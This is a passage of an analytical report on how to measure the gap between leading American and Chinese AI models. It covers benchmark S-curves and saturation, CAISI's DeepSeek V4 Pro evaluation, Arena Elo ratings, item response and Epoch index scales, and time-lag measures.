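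Researchers have found S-curves in several settings. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen that fitted them to scores on two broad tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits one to the best score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, though models trained with similar amounts often score very differently. For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-curve whose upper limit is estimated, so a training method's scores can level off well below 100%.

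Fogelson and colleagues derive the curve from the scaling law for loss. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and every token must be right. If L is the reducible loss, the model gets each token right with a probability of about e^(−L). If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

accuracy = e^(−L × T) = e^(−A × T × C^(−α))

The benchmark score follows an S-curve when plotted against log C. Near the top of the curve, the error rate is roughly L × T, so halving the errors takes the same 90-fold increase in computation as halving the reducible loss. The derivation is idealized because it ignores that a model can often recover from an early mistake and that many different wordings can be correct.

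The S-curve makes a constant advantage look as if it is changing. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the computation multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 2.2. The table shows what a leader with a constant tenfold advantage in computation would score as both sides improve, ignoring lucky guesses.

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Difference | Ratio of error rates |
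|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3% | 2.3 points | 1.02 |
| 10% | 19.6% | 9.6 points | 1.12 |
| 40% | 59.5% | 19.5 points | 1.48 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 13.7 points | 1.84 |
| 90% | 95.2% | 5.2 points | 2.08 |
| 98% | 99.1% | 1.1 points | 2.18 |

The difference in scores grows from 2 points to almost 20 and then shrinks to 1, although the leader always has ten times the computation. Someone who began measuring when the follower scored 10% would at first report a widening lead, while someone who began at 40% would report that the follower was catching up. The ratio of the follower's error rate to the leader's rises throughout and levels off at 2.2.

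### Catching up, saturation and tuning to the test

When a percentage gap shrinks because the follower is really catching up, the follower's odds of success grow faster than the leader's, and the gap also narrows on new and harder tests.

A lead can also shrink through saturation, when both sides score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. The gap then reappears on a harder test. Stanford HAI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which were 1% apart on MMLU but 9% apart on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, scores on MMLU-Pro were close together too, with the 15 leading models all between 87% and 91.2%.

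Chance makes small gaps even harder to interpret. If two models each have a true success rate of about 90% and take a 200-question test, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3 points, so a 3-point lead may be due to chance. On a 12,000-question test, about the size of MMLU-Pro, the standard error is 0.4 points.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, which on the paper's scale means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

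The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep the largest tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions was treated as if it had 100. When they used the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking from most to least saturated changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Tests with more questions were less saturated, and tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

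A gap can also shrink when developers tune their models to the test. A developer can train a model on a public benchmark's questions or close copies of them, and questions can also end up in the training text by accident. Training on test questions narrows the gap only if the follower does more of it than the leader, and American companies have been accused of it too. Stanford HAI mentions criticism in 2025 that Meta had used specialized variants of Llama 4 to improve its rankings and may have trained on test data, which Meta disputed.

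If tuning is the cause, the follower should do worse on unseen tests of the same skill, which is why some tests are kept private. But private questions don't necessarily prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though they studied only four private ones.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup for mistakes, it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

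Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions were not public. One was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning, though a few outside parties may have seen these questions. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language.

The table compares V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring American model in the evaluation. The last three columns follow from CAISI's scores.

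| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Difference | Ratio of error rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% | 39 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
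| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 | undefined | undefined |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 led V4 by 3 points on SMT 2025, a set of competition problems, and by 34 points on PortBench. Measured by errors, the lead was larger on SMT, where V4 made four times as many mistakes as GPT-5.5, compared with two and a half times as many on PortBench. The odds ratios, 4.1 on SMT and 4.5 on PortBench, make the two leads look about equal.

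That near-match may be a coincidence. CAISI rounds its scores to whole percentages, so GPT-5.5's 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%. With both scores rounded, the odds ratio on SMT could be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.4, compared with 4.3 to 4.7 on PortBench. Near 100%, a few questions largely determine the ratio, and at 100% it has no finite value. PortBench also uses continuous scoring, so its percentages probably represent average credit, and the odds calculated from them are only a rough guide.

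The ceiling can explain the small gap on SMT, but not all the small gaps in the table. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% on four of the tests, but its lead over V4 was 33 or 34 points on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 and 5 to 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience. If all four tests have a ceiling of 100%, GPT-5.5 was about equally far from it on each.

SWE-Bench Verified may have a lower ceiling. Its tasks come from real software projects, and Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings that many of the tasks models most often fail have faulty tests that reject working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect how much of the projects a model saw during training. A low ceiling, tuning and V4's real strength could each have contributed to the seven-point gap.

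Secrecy doesn't explain the whole pattern either. V4's largest deficit in points was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from 285 hacking challenges on an existing training platform and did not list as held out. CAISI estimated V4's score there from a subset of the challenges. V4 may be weaker at cybersecurity.

The size of the lead also depends on how the results are averaged. GPT-5.5 leads by 14 points if the nine benchmarks count equally, and by 20 if the five domains do, because the three mathematics tests, where the models were almost level, then count as one. CAISI weighted the domains equally when it combined the results into a single capability score.

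### Two sets of tests for the same model

V4 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, a lag of about two months. It matched the older GPT-5 on CAISI's suite, a lag of about eight months. V4 did worst on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which DeepSeek's report had left out.

A developer that chooses its own tests has a reason to leave out those that make its model look weak. Leaving them out can affect the headline result in the same way as tuning the model to the tests. But the difference between the suites doesn't prove that DeepSeek chose its tests for that reason. The suites also cover different skills, and a model can be close to the frontier on science questions but far behind in hacking.

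The best way to detect tuning would be to compare results on public and private questions of the same kind. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified come closest, since both test programming, and V4's deficit was much larger on PortBench, which is private. But PortBench involves rewriting a complete tool in another language, while SWE-Bench Verified involves changing code in an existing project, so the difference in V4's deficit is consistent with tuning but doesn't show that it took place.

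The weakness of private tests is that outsiders can't check them. When CAISI published its results, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench, so nobody outside could judge whether the tasks were fair, the marking was sound, or the choice of programming languages favored some models. CAISI is also part of the US government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap where CAISI showed a widening one.

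CAISI said it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them based on results. If so, it didn't pick tests because V4 had failed them, but the suite could still have been unbalanced, since an evaluator may know before testing which skills favor which models. The ARC-AGI-2 result is better evidence against bias, because an independent foundation wrote the questions and the gap was almost the same as on PortBench.

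### The figures behind the "narrowing" headlines

Many reports that China has nearly caught up trace back to four benchmarks in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The gap on each benchmark is the best American score minus the best Chinese score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
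| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the web summary of the same chapter, describes MMLU and HumanEval as saturated. The gap may therefore have narrowed only because scores were close to the maximum.

The ceiling can't fully explain why the American lead on MMLU shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3. A 17.5-point gap means the leader's odds of answering correctly were at least twice the follower's. With that same advantage, its lead could fall to 0.3 points only if it answered about 99.7% of the questions correctly, and no model was near that level. Chinese models must have gained on American ones on this test, whether through real improvement or tuning.

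The result for MMMU is less clear. The best score rose from 59.4%, by Google's Gemini, to 78.2%, by OpenAI's o1. The American lead fell from 13.5 points to 8.1, which puts the best Chinese models at 45.9% and 70.1%. Chinese models were catching up by this measure and by the ratio of odds, which fell from 1.7 to 1.5. But they only roughly kept pace by the ratio of error rates, which rose slightly from 1.33 to 1.37.

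In its section on the two countries, the 2026 edition replaces this series with Arena ratings. Its 2.7% is a lead of 39 rating points divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. TNW's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), an article on a technology news site, treated the two scales as one trend and reported a fall to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023". The older figures are differences in the share of questions answered correctly, so subtracting 2.7% from them is meaningless. They also date from the end of 2023, not May, and the range leaves out the 13.5-point gap on MMMU.

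Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, produces a separate series. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The figure of around 3% that China Daily reported in October belongs to this series and is unrelated to Stanford HAI's 2.7%, which appears in the same article.

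*最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), gives the scores behind the 3% estimate. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, published the estimate on October 5. He compared results on LiveBench, which tests models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4.

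The difference is 2.3 points, which would round to 2. Divided by the leader's score, it is 2.8%, which rounds to 3. The published figure is therefore almost certainly a ratio of scores, not a difference in percentage points. The gap looks larger when measured by errors. If the scores are percentages correct, V4.1 Flash missed 18.9% and the Anthropic model 16.6%, so the Chinese model made about 14% more errors. The Anthropic model's odds of a correct answer were 1.17 times those of V4.1 Flash.

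The ceiling doesn't explain the fall from 15% to 3%. If the earlier figure was also a ratio and the leader scored above 50% then, the leader's odds were at least 1.35 times the follower's, compared with 1.17 in October. So the best Chinese model did move closer to the best American one on LiveBench. The scores can't show how much of this came from tuning, or whether the same thing happened on tests like PortBench.

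The series can also jump with a single release, because it follows only the best model on each side. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth overall, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Lea cautioned that such rankings change, and a new American model could widen the gap again within weeks.

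## Elo ratings and combined capability indices

Because benchmarks saturate, analysts who track AI models over several years often use scales without a ceiling. An Elo rating comes from contests between models, while a combined capability index merges the results of many benchmarks into one number. Both use nearly the same formula, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

### The Elo formula and the 2.7% lead

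Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised his rating system for chess. If one player has the rating A and the other has the rating B, the first player's expected chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. Each 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

Arena applies the formula to language models by treating each human vote between two answers as a game. In March 2026 the highest-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the highest-rated Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Leaving ties aside, that 39-point gap gave the American model odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so voters would be expected to prefer its answer about 56% of the time.

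Stanford HAI gives the 39-point gap as 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating. That percentage has no meaning, because the rating formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating, which would change the percentage but none of the predictions.

| Change to every rating | American model | Chinese model | Expected win rate | "Percentage lead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
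| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 56% | 8.4% |
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 56% | 2.7% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 56% | 1.6% |

The percentage lead also falls as models improve, even if the lead in points stays the same. A 39-point lead is 3.9% when the follower has 1,000 points and 2.6% when it has 1,500. The percentage depends, too, on which model's rating is the divisor. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because it divides by the leader's rating in the first case and the follower's in the second.

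Converting the ratings to win rates avoids this problem. The American lead of more than 300 points in May 2023 corresponds to over 85% of votes, and the 5-point lead in February 2025 corresponds to 50.7%. The share later rose to 56%, but this increase is small compared with the earlier fall. Stanford HAI's statement that the gap has "effectively closed" fairly describes how people vote.

### What Arena's votes reward

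A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The ratings therefore measure visitors' preferences on the questions they choose to ask. Long answers with headings and bullet points tend to do well, so Arena offers an adjustment, called style control, that estimates the effect of length and formatting and removes it. Stanford HAI used the adjusted ratings. Style control doesn't correct for what voters don't know, however. If a long proof contains a subtle mistake, only a voter who can follow the proof will mark the answer down.

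A mix of mostly easy prompts can also hide differences between models by capping the Elo lead, even though the scale has no ceiling in theory. Suppose only one prompt in ten is hard enough for voters to tell two models apart. They always prefer the stronger model on those prompts and choose at random on the rest. The stronger model then wins 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 points. It could become far better at the hard prompts without gaining another point against this rival.

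The American model would have its actual 39-point lead on Arena if voters always preferred it on one prompt in nine and chose at random on the rest. It would have the same lead if its answers were slightly more pleasant to read on every prompt, so readers can't distinguish the two cases from the rating alone.

Results also depend on the type of prompt. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, building the part of a website that users see. In the broader text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Voters can click through a web page, so they are better judges of front-end work than of proofs, but they can't see whether the code behind the page is secure.

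Developers can also adapt to Arena. In a 2025 analysis described by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued that rankings become less reliable if companies can test model variants privately. If a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance shifts each rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest of the ten ratings will on average be 15 points too high. Singh and colleagues also showed that training on more data of the kind Arena collects improves results on tests derived from Arena, and that companies have unequal access to such data. Whether these effects widen or narrow the gap between the two countries depends on whose companies benefit more.

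### How an item response model works

An item response model replaces the second player with a task. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of success. The logarithm of the odds of success is θ − δ, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, on every task.

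Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so the evaluator estimates them from a table with one row for each model and one column for each task, where 1 marks a success and 0 a failure. A program starts with guesses for all the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ), calculates the chance of success in each cell, and adjusts the guesses until the observed results become as likely as possible. A task that only strong models solve receives a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks receives a high ability.

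As with Elo ratings, the zero is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences unchanged. Percentage leads are therefore no more meaningful for abilities than for Arena ratings.

### CAISI's combined score

CAISI used this simplest version of the method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, citing its simplicity and strong predictive performance. It fitted the statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. The five domains had equal weight, as did the benchmarks within each domain. Every AI model had the same supporting software and the same limits on how much text it could process.

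CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale that it labels "IRT-estimated Elo". It describes 200 points as a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the matching figure of 400 points for a tenfold increase in a later CAISI chart. (The article writes "probability" where it should write "odds": a tenfold increase from even odds raises the probability from 50% to 91%.)

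| Model | CAISI's score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, which means its odds of success on any given task were about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 40 points, and the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18. V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by only 51 points, with a margin of error of 54, so those two models may be equally capable.

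The figure of 14 looks too high beside CAISI's benchmark percentages. The odds ratio is 5.2 or less on eight of the nine benchmarks and has no finite value on the ninth, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The lower ratios can be reconciled with the figure of 14 if the tasks within a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, because averaging over such tasks hides much of a lead. If half the tasks in a benchmark had a difficulty of 400 and the other half 1,660, V4 would solve 91% of the easy half and 0.7% of the hard half, or 46% overall. GPT-5.5 would solve 99% and 9%, or 54% overall. The odds ratio between 54% and 46% is only 1.4, although GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4's odds of solving each task.

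### Why one Elo lead is 39 points and another is 460

Arena's 39-point gap and CAISI's 460-point gap differ partly because they compare different models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the top American model on Arena in March, and CAISI put it only 199 points above V4, which is about three times the odds. GPT-5.5 and V4 were both released in late April, after Stanford HAI took its figures from Arena.

The larger reason is that a point on Arena refers to the odds of winning a vote, while a point on CAISI's scale refers to the odds of solving a task. When both models solve a task, neither has beaten the other. We can calculate what CAISI's 460 points would be on Arena if voters always chose a correct answer over a wrong one and tossed a coin when both answers were right or both were wrong.

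| Difficulty of the task | V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Lead in votes (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 99% | 29 |
| 800 | 50% | 93% | 161 |
| 1,030 | 21% | 79% | 230 |
| 1,260 | 7% | 50% | 161 |
| 1,660 | 0.7% | 9% | 29 |

A 460-point lead on CAISI's scale would be at most 230 points on Arena's, even with perfect voters and tasks chosen to maximize the lead. If visitors mostly asked questions that V4 gets right nine times in ten, the lead would be 29 points. A small lead on Arena and a large one on CAISI's scale can therefore both be correct. Although both scales are called Elo, it would make no sense to subtract or average the two leads.

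### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that the latter funded. Epoch AI now runs the index independently. Epoch AI builds it from scores on 41 benchmarks and not from results on individual tasks, so the formula needs a third quantity, the slope α:

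expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks. The invented benchmark above would have a shallow slope because half of it is very easy and half is very hard.

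Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has one of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

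A 10-point lead on ECI multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. The odds ratio for a given ECI gap therefore depends on the benchmark, whereas a given gap on CAISI's scale corresponds to a single odds ratio.

The index is useful mainly because it can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, but a third model shares one with each of them. The third model links the two tests, so the index can place all three models on one scale. The index relies heavily on such links. The 2025 version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

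The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and relies on the other two sources to limit the bias. It also mentions some evidence that open-weight models are more aggressively tuned to benchmarks, which would mean the index understates the gap between them and closed models. The index excludes Arena's votes because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

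A benchmark has the most influence on a model's score when its slope is steep, its results are consistent and its difficulty is close to the model's level. The weights follow from these properties, whereas CAISI sets the weights for its five domains by hand. Under the current rules, a model enters the index only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI's current fitting method is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible scores for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the model's score, along with a 90% interval. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one index point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

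| | Arena | CAISI's score | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Human votes between two answers | Results on single tasks from 16 benchmarks | Scores on 41 benchmarks |
| Weights | Depend on what visitors ask | Five domains count equally | Follow from the statistical fit |
| Unit | 400 points = tenfold odds of winning a vote | 400 points = tenfold odds of solving a task | 20 points = the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 |

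### The gap in index points, December 2025 to September 2026

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can change old scores, so the gap between two models has to be calculated from scores in the same release. The next table uses Epoch AI's data as of September 1, 2026, with 90% intervals in brackets. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were still the highest-scoring American and Chinese models on that date.

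| Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2: 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | DeepSeek-V3.2: 146.5 (144.8–147.7) | 6.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | Kimi K2.6: 151.0 (149.4–152.6) | 10.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Kimi K3: 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 |

The gap grew by more than half and then fell by half. Much of the fall came from one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on July 16. Before then, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.6, and the gap was 8.9 points.

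Some of the earlier growth comes from an uneven comparison, because GPT-5.5 Pro is a version that uses more computation per answer and GPT-5.2 is not. Using GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 155.1, would make the December gap 8.6 points. Chance may explain more of the growth. If the errors in the scores are independent, the 90% margin of error is about 4 points for the rise from 6.8 to 10.7 and about 5 points for the fall to 5.2. Both changes are close to the limit of what the index can detect. These margins are rough because Epoch AI fits all the models together, so the errors probably aren't fully independent.

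New data can also change the trend between two past dates. The next table shows the same two pairs of models in four releases: Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, and its releases from May, the middle of the year and September 2026.

| Release | GPT-5.2 minus DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro minus Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | 7.4 | – |
| May 2026 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Mid-2026 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
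| September 2026 | 6.8 | 10.7 |

Comparing the two pairs of models using the May scores shows an almost constant gap, but using the September scores for the same four models shows a gap that widened by more than half. Mixing scores from different releases can distort the gap further. Subtracting DeepSeek-V3.2's May score of 146.5 from GPT-5.2's original score of 152.0 gives a gap of only 5.6 points when calculated from the unrounded scores.

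Most of the change comes from GPT-5.5 Pro, whose score rose by 2.4 points between May and September, while Kimi K2.6's fell by 0.6. Scores at the top of the scale are the hardest to estimate, because few benchmarks are difficult enough to test the best models. Ho and colleagues warned that difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because so few models do well on them.

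The intervals in the earlier releases were wide. The first published scores for the December pair were 152.0 (148.8–157.2) for GPT-5.2 and 144.6 (141.0–147.2) for DeepSeek-V3.2. In May, the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8–167.5) overlapped with the one for Kimi K2.6 (148.4–159.3). Much of the uncertainty probably concerned the scale as a whole, since even GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 150, had an interval of 146.4–157.6 in that release. An error in the scale would have moved both models' scores in the same direction, so the overlap does not mean that the two were plausibly level.

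### Whether a point is worth the same everywhere

Saying that the gap grew from 6.8 to 10.7 points requires what Stevens called an interval scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

The best argument that these scales have equal units is that their scores are related to quantities measured in other ways. An item response model uses log-odds, which can rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation, as in Mertens and colleagues' fit for MMLU-Pro. Where this holds, equal steps on the scale correspond to multiplying computation by the same factor.

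The scores also track METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

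If that relation were exact, both measures would have sped up by the same percentage at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead estimates that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. Both estimates are uncertain, but both suggest that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A straight line that fits well across many models can still be a poor guide to how much progress, or a gap, has changed.

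A straight-line relation between the ECI and a logarithm also doesn't show that the logarithm is the right unit. If we take the relation at face value, we could replace the ECI with a score that equals 1 for GPT-5 and doubles with every 5-point rise in the ECI.

| Date | Gap in ECI points | Gap on the doubling scale |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| July 2026 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

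Between December and July the gap shrank by a quarter in index points but nearly tripled on the other scale, although both columns rank the models in the same order. Frederic Lord's argument applies here too. Test results alone can't show which column has equal units, because the logistic curve is an assumption. Ho and colleagues explained that they expected scores to rise roughly in proportion to capability, except where a test is far too easy or far too hard, and chose the logistic function as a smooth approximation.

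The second assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues wrote that this is "of course not the case" but adopted the assumption for simplicity. In their results, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model can perform at the level of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. That five-point difference is as large as the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

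Uneven skills matter most when a general score is used to judge a particular skill. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute applied the item response method to cybersecurity alone. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on this measure. That same month, Kimi K3 cut the gap on the general ECI to about 5 points. Its cybersecurity score is less precise than those of other models because it rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

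One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. But a lead then has four components, and a follower may catch up on some while falling behind on others. Anyone who wants a single gap must again decide how to weight the four.

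The method's origins in school testing cause another problem. A typical exam has thousands of students and a few dozen questions, whereas CAISI had 35 models, and one benchmark alone had 285 tasks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard methods work less well with few models, many tasks and a lopsided distribution of abilities. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and still concluded that combined scores contain substantial noise that leaderboards don't measure.

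Two scales that measured the same ability, each in units of constant size, would give the same relative size for any two gaps, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. On CAISI's scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 199 points above V4, and GPT-5.5 scores 261 points above Opus 4.6, so the second gap is larger. In the September ECI data, the same gaps are 5.7 and 3.7 points, so the first is larger. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain this disagreement.

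Artificial Analysis' tests show a clearer conflict between measures. On AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks that require products such as spreadsheets, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives Kimi K3 an Elo rating of 1,543, up 727 points from Kimi K2.6, against 1,574 for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot AI's new model therefore closed 96% of the gap between its predecessor and the leader in Elo points, compared with 55% in ECI points. The lead also varies between Artificial Analysis' own tests. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 31 Elo points on AA-Briefcase but by 92 on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

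## Time lag in months

Unlike a gap in index points, a lag in months doesn't depend on how the scale spaces its points.

Let L(t) be the highest score of any model that the leader has released by date t, and let F(t) be the same for the follower. The backward-looking lag at date t is

t − s, where s is the first date with L(s) ≥ F(t)

This is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. Rescaling the scores leaves it unchanged, and the proof takes two lines. For any strictly increasing function g,

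L(s) ≥ F(t) exactly when g(L(s)) ≥ g(F(t))

The first date s that satisfies one condition is therefore also the first that satisfies the other, and t − s stays the same.

Measuring a lead as a time lag is an older idea than AI benchmarks. From the 1970s, the Slovenian economist Pavle Sicherl promoted it in economic statistics as "time distance". He compared countries by how many years apart they reached the same level of an indicator, such as income per head.

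Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, and scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's index data of September 1. The first American model above that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on March 5 and scored 158.6. The lag was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months. On the doubling scale from the previous section, Kimi K3 scores 2.8 and GPT-5.4 Pro 3.3, but the lag is the same because the release dates don't change.

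Because the frontier moves in steps, this definition gives the shortest reasonable figure. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, scored 156.2, slightly less than Kimi K3. Counting from that model makes the lag 5.3 months. Drawing a straight line between the two American models gives 4.9 months. The line makes the result depend on the scale's spacing again, but using the doubling scale changes it by only about one day.

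The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. At date t it is u − t, where u is the first date with F(u) ≥ L(t), and the same proof applies. If the leader reaches some level in January and the follower reaches it in August, the seven months are the backward-looking lag in August and the forward-looking lag in January, when they can only be a forecast.

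When both sides improve along straight lines, the two lags have simple formulas:

backward-looking lag = score gap / leader's pace

forward-looking lag = score gap / follower's pace

A follower that improves more slowly than the leader therefore has a forward-looking lag longer than its backward-looking one.

### Which tests and which models

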